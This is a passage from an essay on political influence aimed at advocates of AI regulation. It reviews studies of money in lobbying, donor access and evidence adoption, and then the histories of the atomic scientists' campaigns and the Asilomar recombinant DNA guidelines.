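If money bought influence, they argued, the richer side should have won at least 60 per cent of the time. But 64 issues are too few to test this precisely. The standard error of the 52 per cent figure is:

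√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 64) = 0.0625, or about 6 percentage points

The result is therefore consistent with a true rate of about 40 to 64 per cent. The study is good evidence that the richer side does not win nearly every time, but money could still give it an advantage.

A more detailed model in the same book, which compared each side's resources with its opponents' and allowed for other influences, did show an advantage for the side with more resources. A side seeking change with a large resource deficit (at the 20th percentile) had a 17 per cent chance of getting at least a modest change within two years. With a large surplus (at the 80th percentile), it had a 32 per cent chance. For sides defending existing policy, the chance of success rose from 76 to 94 per cent. These effects weakened or disappeared over four years.

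The opposing sides usually had similar resources, which is one reason money explained so little. Rich organisations often faced other rich organisations, and they also allied with poor ones that had members or a good reputation. If two sides each spend $10 million, the spending can't explain which one wins, but either might have lost if it had spent nothing. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance, and judging by those, money seems to have been more useful for stopping change than for achieving it. Defenders of existing policy won on six of the seven issues where they were much richer. Advocates of change got some change on five of the twelve issues where they were much richer, about the same rate as in the whole sample.

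The president's position mattered more than money. Advocates of change had a 24 per cent chance of success within two years when the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6 per cent chance when it was. These figures may overstate presidential power, since presidents prefer fights they can win. But they give people who want federal AI regulation a reason to worry about an administration that opposes it.

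The sample has gaps that its designers acknowledge. It covers issues before Congress better than those that only agencies or courts handle, and it omits issues on which no organisation lobbied. The Cato Institute's review notes that the concerns of the poor were largely missing from the agenda for this reason. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so an industry that won its privileges in 1980 could look passive in 2000 while still benefiting from them. The fieldwork predates super PACs, through which technology investors now spend heavily on elections. Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, wanted to know more about what causes policy to change. The model explains the success of people defending existing policy better than that of people challenging it.

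### What donors and former staff can get

Kalla and Broockman used an experiment to test whether campaign donors find it easier to get a meeting. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 congressional offices, covering nearly every House member of one party who had not yet sponsored the bill, and asked each to meet about a dozen local members of the group. All these people had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them "local campaign donors", and the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

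| Most senior person who met them | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| As above, or legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The emails were otherwise identical, so either the mention of donations or chance caused the difference. A member or chief of staff met the group in 8 of the 64 offices that had heard about the donations and in 3 of the other 127. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time, but because the numbers are small, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The experiment covered only one group, one party and one bill, and it cannot show why the offices cared. They may have wanted money, or they may have thought donors knew more or felt more strongly.

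In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five American states handled public records requests, and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. This only slightly weakens the congressional result, because the law requires a city to answer a records request, while a member of Congress can refuse a meeting for any reason.

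Access does not guarantee influence. Nine members sponsored CREDO's bill during the study, at the same rate in offices that had heard about donations as in those that had not, and the House never voted on it. Those numbers are too small to show whether the meetings had any effect. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, describes access as nearly worthless in itself but valuable as a way to influence the drafting of bills. It adds that legislators need electoral support and useful information from outsiders. A group with no money to offer may still have useful information.

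Lobbying firms charge for access, so their income gives some idea of what it is worth. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) measured what happened to the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator when that senator left office. These lobbyists kept their knowledge of tax law or Senate procedure, but their connection lost most of its value. Their revenue fell by 24 per cent, immediately and for a long time, and it fell further when the senator had sat on powerful committees. In a column about an earlier version of the paper, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the fall at 20 per cent, or $177,000 a year.

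A senator might leave because his party is becoming unpopular, which could reduce his former staff's lobbying revenue even if he stayed. The researchers therefore also looked at a few unexpected departures and again found a sharp fall in revenue, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). The figures don't quite support their column's conclusion that clients pay lobbyists more for whom they know than for what they know. The lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue, and nobody can tell how much of this came from expertise and how much from other connections in Congress.

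The study's main weakness is that revenue shows what clients pay for, not necessarily what they get. A company might hire a former aide who returns its calls but achieves nothing. The study also relies on legally required lobbying reports, and Draca has since investigated how much lobbying goes unreported.

### Comments on agency rules

Anyone can comment on a proposed agency rule without knowing a senator or giving money. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, tested whether this openness makes influence more equal. They examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between its proposed and final versions. Only business comments predicted the changes. Business also had more influence on rules where it supplied a larger share of the comments.

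This study was observational, so the link may not be wholly causal. An agency that already plans to relax a rule may hint at this to the affected companies, which then ask for what they expect to get. The sample of rules is also small. Public comments leave out the less visible lobbying that happens before an agency publishes its proposal, when groups may be able to keep an idea out of the text altogether.

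Other research suggests why business does well. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes work by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters on 90 rules about toxic substances. Regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups on the other side filed a few general comments. An agency may lose in court if it ignores a detailed technical objection, but it can answer a general plea for safety in a sentence. The two lobbying watchdogs that criticised the drafting of the European code of practice made a similar complaint.

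The White House also reviews major rules before agencies issue them. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee found that rules that drew more lobbying at this stage changed more, and that the changes tended to favour business. The Center campaigns for stronger regulation, but its summary is consistent with the other findings.

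Attention from Congress may reduce the advantage. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the president did not. Companies would therefore have more influence over a technical AI rule that no legislator is watching than over one that Congress follows closely.

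### Showing officials the evidence

Experts often hope that officials will act once they know the facts. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this in two experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations. They valued large studies more than small ones and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings.

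The other experiment tested whether mayors act on research. The researchers invited a randomly chosen group to a session at the annual convention of Brazilian municipalities. There the mayors heard that reminder letters get more taxpayers to pay, and they took home a printed summary. Columbia Business School says the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later. Mayors who had learned of the research were 10 percentage points more likely to have adopted the letters, a relative increase of a third, which implies a rise from about 30 to 40 per cent.

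That is a large effect for one meeting and a leaflet, but the policy was very easy to adopt. A reminder letter is cheap, raises money for the mayor's own government and has no organised opponents, and a mayor can order one without asking a legislature. Compulsory audits of AI developers have none of these advantages, so the experiment only shows how much evidence can influence policy when lack of information is the main obstacle.

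Even good local evidence often fails to change what a government does. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a specialist unit, mostly to test the wording or design of messages to residents. The cities had helped to design the trials and the changes were cheap, but the cities later adopted the tested version in only 27 per cent of the trials, or about 20. Researchers and officials surveyed for the paper had expected a higher rate.

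The strength of the evidence made little difference to what cities adopted. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 30 per cent of the versions that had a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent of those that had seemed to make things worse. They adopted 38 per cent of the third with the largest effects and 17 per cent of the third with the smallest. This suggests that officials paid some attention to results, but each third of the 73 trials contains only about 24, so the difference could be due to chance.

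The best predictor was whether the city already sent the message before the trial. Changing an existing message only meant rewording next year's letter, while starting a new one meant someone had to take on an extra task. Cost doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because DellaVigna and colleagues also found it for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They concluded that the main obstacle was organisational inertia. Their evidence comes from comparing different trials, since nobody assigned cities at random to new or existing messages. The cities had also chosen to run trials, so other cities might use evidence even less.

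One experiment of this kind did concern AI. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy, and published the results in 2023. Emails that told a story engaged legislators at least as well as emails that offered expert information. The researchers measured engagement with the emails and the material they offered, which requires less of a legislator than a meeting and far less than a vote.

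### What a small, expert, poorly funded group can do

Having less money is less of a handicap in lobbying Congress than many people assume. Baumgartner and colleagues found that citizens' groups in their sample spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, while corporations spent more than $1 million. Yet when business fought alone against coalitions of citizens' groups with unions or professional associations, business won nine issues and the coalitions won seven. The citizens' groups probably benefited from having these partners, and a few AI specialists opposing a well-funded industry by themselves would be more like the challengers in the seven unbalanced cases, who won only once.

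Groups can lobby together on one issue even if they disagree about most others. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought over prices, lobbied together for money to buy drugs for uninsured patients, and got additional funding. Each company paid $5,000 towards the campaign and each activist group paid $500. Maraam Dwidar's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies were more likely to change a rule in response to comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. The groups that defeated the federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 were similarly mixed.

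A small group should expect to do better at defending laws than at passing them. Preventing Congress from cancelling SB 53 is easier than getting Congress to enact it for the whole country. When the group does want a new law, when and where it tries matters a great deal. Suppose its work raises its side's chance of success by a fifth, a figure invented for illustration. Using starting figures from the federal sample, the chance rises from 6 to 7.2 per cent if the administration is opposed, and from 24 to 28.8 per cent if it is not, so the same effort gains 4.8 percentage points instead of 1.2. This is an argument for working in the states while the White House is hostile, though the administration can pursue its opponents there too, as it did in Utah.

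The donor experiment is only partly discouraging for such a group. Even when the emails did not mention donations, 43 per cent of offices agreed to a meeting, and about 31 per cent offered at least a legislative assistant or district director. Donors had no clear advantage at that level. Junior policy staff are often the right audience for technical proposals, because they read the bills and brief the member. A group with informed supporters in many districts can therefore get meetings with staff by sending emails. It should be more careful about paying for connections, since a former aide's contacts lose value when the senator they worked for leaves office.

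Expertise probably helps most at agencies, where general appeals achieve little but officials must answer detailed objections. Few public-interest groups can write a comment that explains why a proposed test would miss a dangerous ability in a model, provides data, and offers a better test. Specialists can, and they would do better to write one such comment on an important rule than short comments on twenty rules. The agency can still reject the point, and companies will send detailed comments of their own.

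The trials in American cities suggest asking for changes that officials can fit into work they already do. California already collects incident reports from frontier developers, so adding a question about unauthorised actions by AI agents would be easier than creating a new reporting system. CAISI could likewise add a test to an existing evaluation. But this method works best for small improvements, which some people who fear advanced AI think will not be enough.

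An advocacy group has to be able to keep lobbying for years, whatever it asks for. On 62 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, lobbying went on for at least six years, and some proposals that had failed after two years succeeded by the fourth. A foundation that pays for two years of advocacy and then judges it by the laws passed would often stop too early.

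## How far did the atomic scientists shape nuclear policy?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb are probably the best-known scientists to have lobbied a government. Some of them warned of an arms race before the first bomb exploded. Over the next three decades, they and their successors tried to influence how the United States used the bomb, who controlled it and which weapons it developed next. Their clearest success was a domestic law. They had much less effect when a president believed the Soviet Union would gain from American restraint.

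### Warnings before Hiroshima

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating over international control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr left Roosevelt thinking that he had made an impression, but he had mainly made the president suspect he might be a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

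The next attempt came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had finished its main work for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) notes that its scientists had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos, who were still building the weapons. On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago staff on the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes a flurry of activity after the briefing, and on 11 June seven scientists, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed a report.

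*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, whether or not the reader believed in international control. If an agreement was possible, such an attack might ruin it, because other countries would hardly trust a state that had built the weapon in secret and used it without warning. The report recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was impossible, it argued, the United States should still wait, because the first explosion would start an arms race, and within five or six years a cheaper production method would give the country a substantial stockpile.

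The report went to the Interim Committee, whose scientific panel consisted of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos. The panel said it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the committee confirmed its earlier advice to use the bomb, and less than seven weeks later the United States destroyed Hiroshima. In July Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, collected 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, who never saw it.

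The people who advised against Franck's group were also physicists, and more senior ones, so the group did not lose for lack of technical knowledge. Officials wanted to know how to end the war, while Franck's group was mostly writing about the years after it. The group was partly right about those years. It expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that this would take twenty years. But the group also wrote that only a lack of trust, and not a lack of desire for agreement, could prevent international control, and that is very doubtful given what historians have since learned about Stalin.

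### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. In October 1945 Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped write. The bill would have put atomic research under a part-time commission that could include military officers, and would have punished security breaches with up to ten years in prison. The House Military Affairs Committee at first held one day of hearings.

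Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that Lawrence, Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, did not. They had tolerated military control during the war but wanted to exchange results freely again. Scientists at each laboratory formed an association, and that autumn the associations merged as the Federation of Atomic Scientists.

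The federation worked from a small office in Washington. About thirty scientists came to the capital between October and December, according to the historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote. The American Physical Society says the laboratories sent people to meet senators three times a week. The scientists also found allies with members in every district. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* mentions unions and civic groups, including the Farm Bureau. Their protests flooded the House committee, which began to rewrite the bill, TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported.

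In Congress they reached Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas and, more importantly, Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut. McMahon became chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy and hired the physicist Edward Condon to advise it. On 20 December he introduced a rival bill, which gave control to a civilian commission and supported the spread of scientific information.

Other people had their own reasons to oppose the May-Johnson bill. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre. Truman's budget officials complained that it would give the president too little power over the commission, and Truman withdrew his support. Many Americans disliked the idea of generals running a new industry in peacetime. The scientists' main contribution was probably delay. The bill might have passed within weeks of Hiroshima, but their protests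 gave its other opponents time to act.

They had less control over the bill that replaced it. In February 1946 newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had run a spy ring in Canada, and senators became more anxious about secrecy. TIME's *All Over Again* says the committee agreed throughout five months of argument that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, though scientists insisted there was no secret to keep. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created the five-member civilian commission that the scientists wanted. But it also allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted information with intent to injure the United States, when the scientists had campaigned against a penalty of ten years in prison. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes such penalties to last-minute changes.

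Civilian control didn't slow the production of weapons. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. Under President Eisenhower, the armed forces gained custody of nearly all of them. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, quotes a furious letter from Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill. By 1948 he thought the commission was reluctant to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". The law had put civilians in charge of running the nuclear programme, but the president and Congress still decided its purpose.

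### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

The scientists' larger aim was to stop countries from building bombs at all. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee on international control under Dean Acheson, his deputy. It relied on a board of consultants that included Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Most of the others knew almost nothing about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them the physics and then wrote most of the plan.

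The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries could own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was secretly serving a weapons programme. It therefore proposed that a United Nations authority own all the mines and carry out all dangerous work. Any national uranium mine would then break the rules, whatever its owner intended. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no single country would have them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

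One part of the plan was bad science. Oppenheimer hoped that denaturing reactor fuel, by mixing in another isotope, would make it useless for bombs, so that countries could safely run their own power stations. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it has not worked. The non-physicists on the committee lacked the knowledge to notice the problem, which is a danger of relying on one brilliant adviser.

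Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. His version added swift punishment for violators, removed the great powers' veto on atomic matters and left mining to private companies. It also required a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything important. He presented it on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries ban the bomb first and destroy existing bombs within three months. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

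Baruch's changes made the plan harder for Moscow to accept. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the proposal to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its uranium deposits and its scientific progress, before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. But Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that the plan would have failed even without Baruch's changes. Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and they expected their monopoly to last.

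Inspection was another obstacle. The Americans needed inspectors free enough to find a hidden weapons programme, but such inspectors would also have seen the rest of the Soviet military system. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied both governments. They also doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. Their judgment rests on one historical episode and rather thin Soviet sources, but Gromyko's recollection forty years later supports it. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

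The scientists strongly influenced what the American government proposed. Within a year of Hiroshima, the government had officially offered to give up its most powerful weapon to an international body. Some officials risked little by backing the offer, however, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and could then blame Moscow. The scientists had also spent much of 1946 on the domestic bill. The historian Barton Bernstein thought this left them far less energy to examine the plans for international control, including the mistake about denaturing.

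### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

By 1949 the leading physicists had an official way to advise the government and no longer needed an office in Washington to do it. The Atomic Energy Act had created a General Advisory Committee for the new Atomic Energy Commission, and Oppenheimer chaired it. After the Soviet test that August, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

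All eight members who met at the end of October advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet had a design that worked, and the project would use reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. But the committee gave an all-out effort a better than even chance of success within five years, and its objections were also moral and strategic. Six members wrote that a hydrogen bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. They also thought the existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to promise not to build it. They argued that physical instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the promise. Relying on instruments would have avoided the dispute over inspectors that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

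The commissioners supported the committee by three votes to two. But Lawrence and Edward Teller, a physicist from Los Alamos, lobbied for the hydrogen bomb, as did the military chiefs and Lewis Strauss, one of the dissenting commissioners. So did Brien McMahon, the scientists' old ally, who now led the congressional committee on atomic energy. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when he was told they could, he decided to go ahead.

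Oppenheimer's committee had a formal right to be heard, which the campaigners of 1945 had lacked. But its advice was secret, so it couldn't ask the Farm Bureau to write to senators about it. The scientists were also divided again, which let Truman choose between two sets of experts.

The committee was right that the existing design was poor. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, following the committee's advice would not have stopped the Soviet bomb, though it might have delayed it by denying Soviet scientists evidence that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

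### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Oppenheimer he could resign or face a hearing, and Oppenheimer chose the hearing.

The charges against Oppenheimer included his past friendships with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board questioned him and other witnesses for almost four weeks in the spring of 1954. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands that he understood better. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld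 the decision four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to end.

The case was only partly a punishment for dissent. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers during the war about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union, and the commissioners based their decision on his character and associations. Rabi had opposed the hydrogen bomb in even stronger moral terms, yet he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee. But officials had known about the lie for years and had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 anyway. His advice in 1949 had made him powerful enemies, and they used his old mistakes against him. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

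Scientists who wanted to keep advising the government could easily see that criticising a policy was riskier for them than for someone at a university. Both risked an argument, but an adviser with a security clearance also risked losing the access that made the advice useful.

### Did experts create the ideas behind the 1972 treaty?

The strongest claim for expert influence over nuclear policy concerns the generation after the atomic scientists. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that an American expert community played a key part in creating the shared understanding that made nuclear arms control possible. He called this group an "epistemic community", a term Peter Haas developed. Its members were physicists, economists and strategists at universities and at RAND. Adler conceded that they were several factions, united mainly by having the same opponents.

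The atomic scientists' least obvious idea was that defending a country against missiles could make war more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and that a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the victim's. The victim could still fire back 100, but if the attacker had interceptors that could stop 90, only 10 would arrive. The same interceptors would be nearly useless to a country that was attacked first, since 910 of its enemy's 1,000 warheads would get through. Interceptors are therefore most useful to the side that strikes first. To be sure that 100 warheads would still arrive, the other country would need 190 to survive an attack, which would give it a reason to build 900 more, for a total of 1,900.

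People who believed the argument brought it into the American government when they took jobs under President Kennedy. Soviet scientists heard it partly through the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both sides met unofficially. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the 1964 conference, but their Soviet colleagues were not impressed. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each.

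That sequence fits Adler's account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which each government acted in its own interest. Missile defences were expensive and probably ineffective, because an attacker could overwhelm them with extra warheads for less money. The Soviet government had reason to fear that American engineers would build the better system, and it agreed to talks on missile defence in June 1968, only days after the US Senate voted to fund one. American support for missile defence was weak, and in August 1969 the Nixon administration saved its programme in the Senate by a single vote. James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2017), which Zaidi and Dafoe cite as an example of the power of public opinion, portrays Nixon as privately sceptical of the doctrine behind the treaty he signed. He may have accepted limits on missile defence because Congress was reluctant to pay for it.

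The agreements of 1972 also support the simpler account, because they did not ban missiles that carry several warheads. Many arms control specialists wanted such a ban, for much the same reason that they opposed defences. They got their way on defences, which performed badly, but not on these missiles, which performed well and which the United States was ahead in building. The United States and the Soviet Union both went on to deploy thousands of these warheads.

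Still, interests don't explain everything. A government that fears its rival's defences could build more missiles instead, and until the late 1960s neither government treated a ban on defences as an obvious bargain. Adler claimed that his approach explains why the superpowers cooperated through arms control in the first place, and he is persuasive on this narrower point. The specialists had worked out what the two sides could trade and why the trade would make each safer. American scientists also helped turn voters against the defences by warning residents of Chicago and other cities about nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. They may have influenced Nixon more through those residents than through the theory of deterrence.

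The best test of Adler's case would be records of what Soviet leaders said to one another before 1972. His case would be much stronger if they had discussed the danger that defences would encourage a first strike than if they had talked only about cost and American technology. Adler and Haas (1992) acknowledged in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial*, a Spanish translation of their essay, that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts have helped to create. The two governments decided whether to have a treaty, but experts probably determined much of its form, as American chip specialists may have done with the export rule of 2022.

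### Advantages that few experts have

In 1945 almost everyone who understood the bomb had worked on it in secret for the American, British or Canadian government. Congress could not get a second opinion from industry, because no independent nuclear industry existed. With AI, by contrast, private companies do most of the development and much of the science is public, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out. A legislator who doubts an outside researcher can ask a developer, which probably has newer information but also has its own interests.

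The physicists also had great prestige. Many Americans believed that they had ended the war, and *Time* put Oppenheimer on its cover in 1948. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown that the danger was real. AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are famous too, but they are warning about a catastrophe that has not happened.

Finally, the scientists became involved before there was any law on atomic energy. The US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) opens with a reference to the field's "unknown factors". In 1945 lobbyists had little existing policy to protect, and Congress had to pass something. By 1949 the country had an atomic energy commission, a chain of bomb factories and an air force that planned to use the bomb, and the same scientists lost. American AI policy is somewhere in between, with a few state laws and no comprehensive federal one,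 but the AI companies already have products and investors to defend.

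## Did biologists regulate themselves or shape their regulators?

In 1973 molecular biologists began to warn that some of their own experiments might be dangerous. Like the atomic scientists, they got involved before there was any law on the subject, and no industry had yet formed around the new methods. Within three years a government agency was imposing safety rules that the biologists had largely designed. The biologists then helped persuade Congress not to pass a law. Admirers treat this as a model of how scientists can manage a new risk, while critics think the biologists mostly protected themselves from outside control.

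### Cancer genes in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the added DNA each time it divides. They can then make many copies of a single gene, or get the bacteria to produce a protein such as insulin.

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals, to bacterial DNA. The group planned to put this DNA into living *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, had heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to ask whether he realised how dangerous it was. If the bacteria escaped and colonised people, they might spread a cause of cancer. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, says that Berg reacted with some annoyance and disbelief but consulted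 colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

Few laboratories could have copied Berg's method, but in June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting about a much easier way to join DNA from almost any two organisms. The audience saw how useful this was, but some also imagined gut bacteria that made botulinum toxin or resisted antibiotics. The audience voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the hazards and, by a smaller majority, to publish the letter.

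### The moratorium and Asilomar

The academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. It urged only caution with other animal DNA. The committee couldn't punish anyone, but Grace found that everyone observed the moratorium. It helped that the field was small, that many of its leaders had signed the request and that the pause would last only until a conference could meet. The committee had also kept the list of experiments short so that others would accept it.

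About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. The main principle in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that every experiment should include containment whose strength matched the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous to do with any containment then available.

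They had very little data for these estimates. Participants often called the dangers speculative, and most of them probably lacked the knowledge of infectious disease needed to assess those dangers. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. They did expect to relax the rules as they learned more. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

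On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone. According to Grace, this frightened many participants and made them more willing to agree on recommendations the next day. The organisers had planned not to hold a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on voting and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly. Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against. Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the easier method together, later complained that people had been afraid to speak their minds, so support may have been weaker than the vote suggests.

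### Rules attached to grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed suites, and three levels of biological containment, and banned a few kinds of experiment.

For riskier experiments, the NIH required bacteria so weak that, in tests meant to imitate conditions outside the laboratory, no more than one in 100 million could keep the added DNA going. But bacteria are numerous. An invented spill of one millilitre of dense culture might contain a billion of them:

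1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10

About ten bacteria could still pass on the DNA, so the rules combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers. Grace adds that the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than scientists had believed.

The guidelines bound researchers through their grants. A university that accepted NIH money agreed to follow them and set up a biosafety committee to check experiments, and the NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. It did so to Martin Cline, a Los Angeles researcher who treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval. This method needed no new law or inspectors, and the NIH could revise the rules quickly.

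The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed anyway, and Grace concludes that companies followed the guidelines more strictly than most universities because they could spend more on safety and had strong incentives to comply. The evidence is mostly the recollections of people who designed the system, and nobody inspected the companies. University scientists did sometimes break the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

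NIH (2026) still describes its guidelines as a condition of its awards. A draft replacement, published in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend them beyond recombinant DNA to natural pathogens and toxins, and would cover all such research at any institution with NIH funding, regardless of who paid for it. The agency also asks the public how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions without NIH funding.

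Copying the method for AI would require an agency that frontier developers depend on for money as heavily as biologists depended on the NIH, and no such agency exists. The Pentagon's attempt to use a contract to change Anthropic's policy shows how weak financial pressure is against a company with other customers.

### The Cambridge hearings

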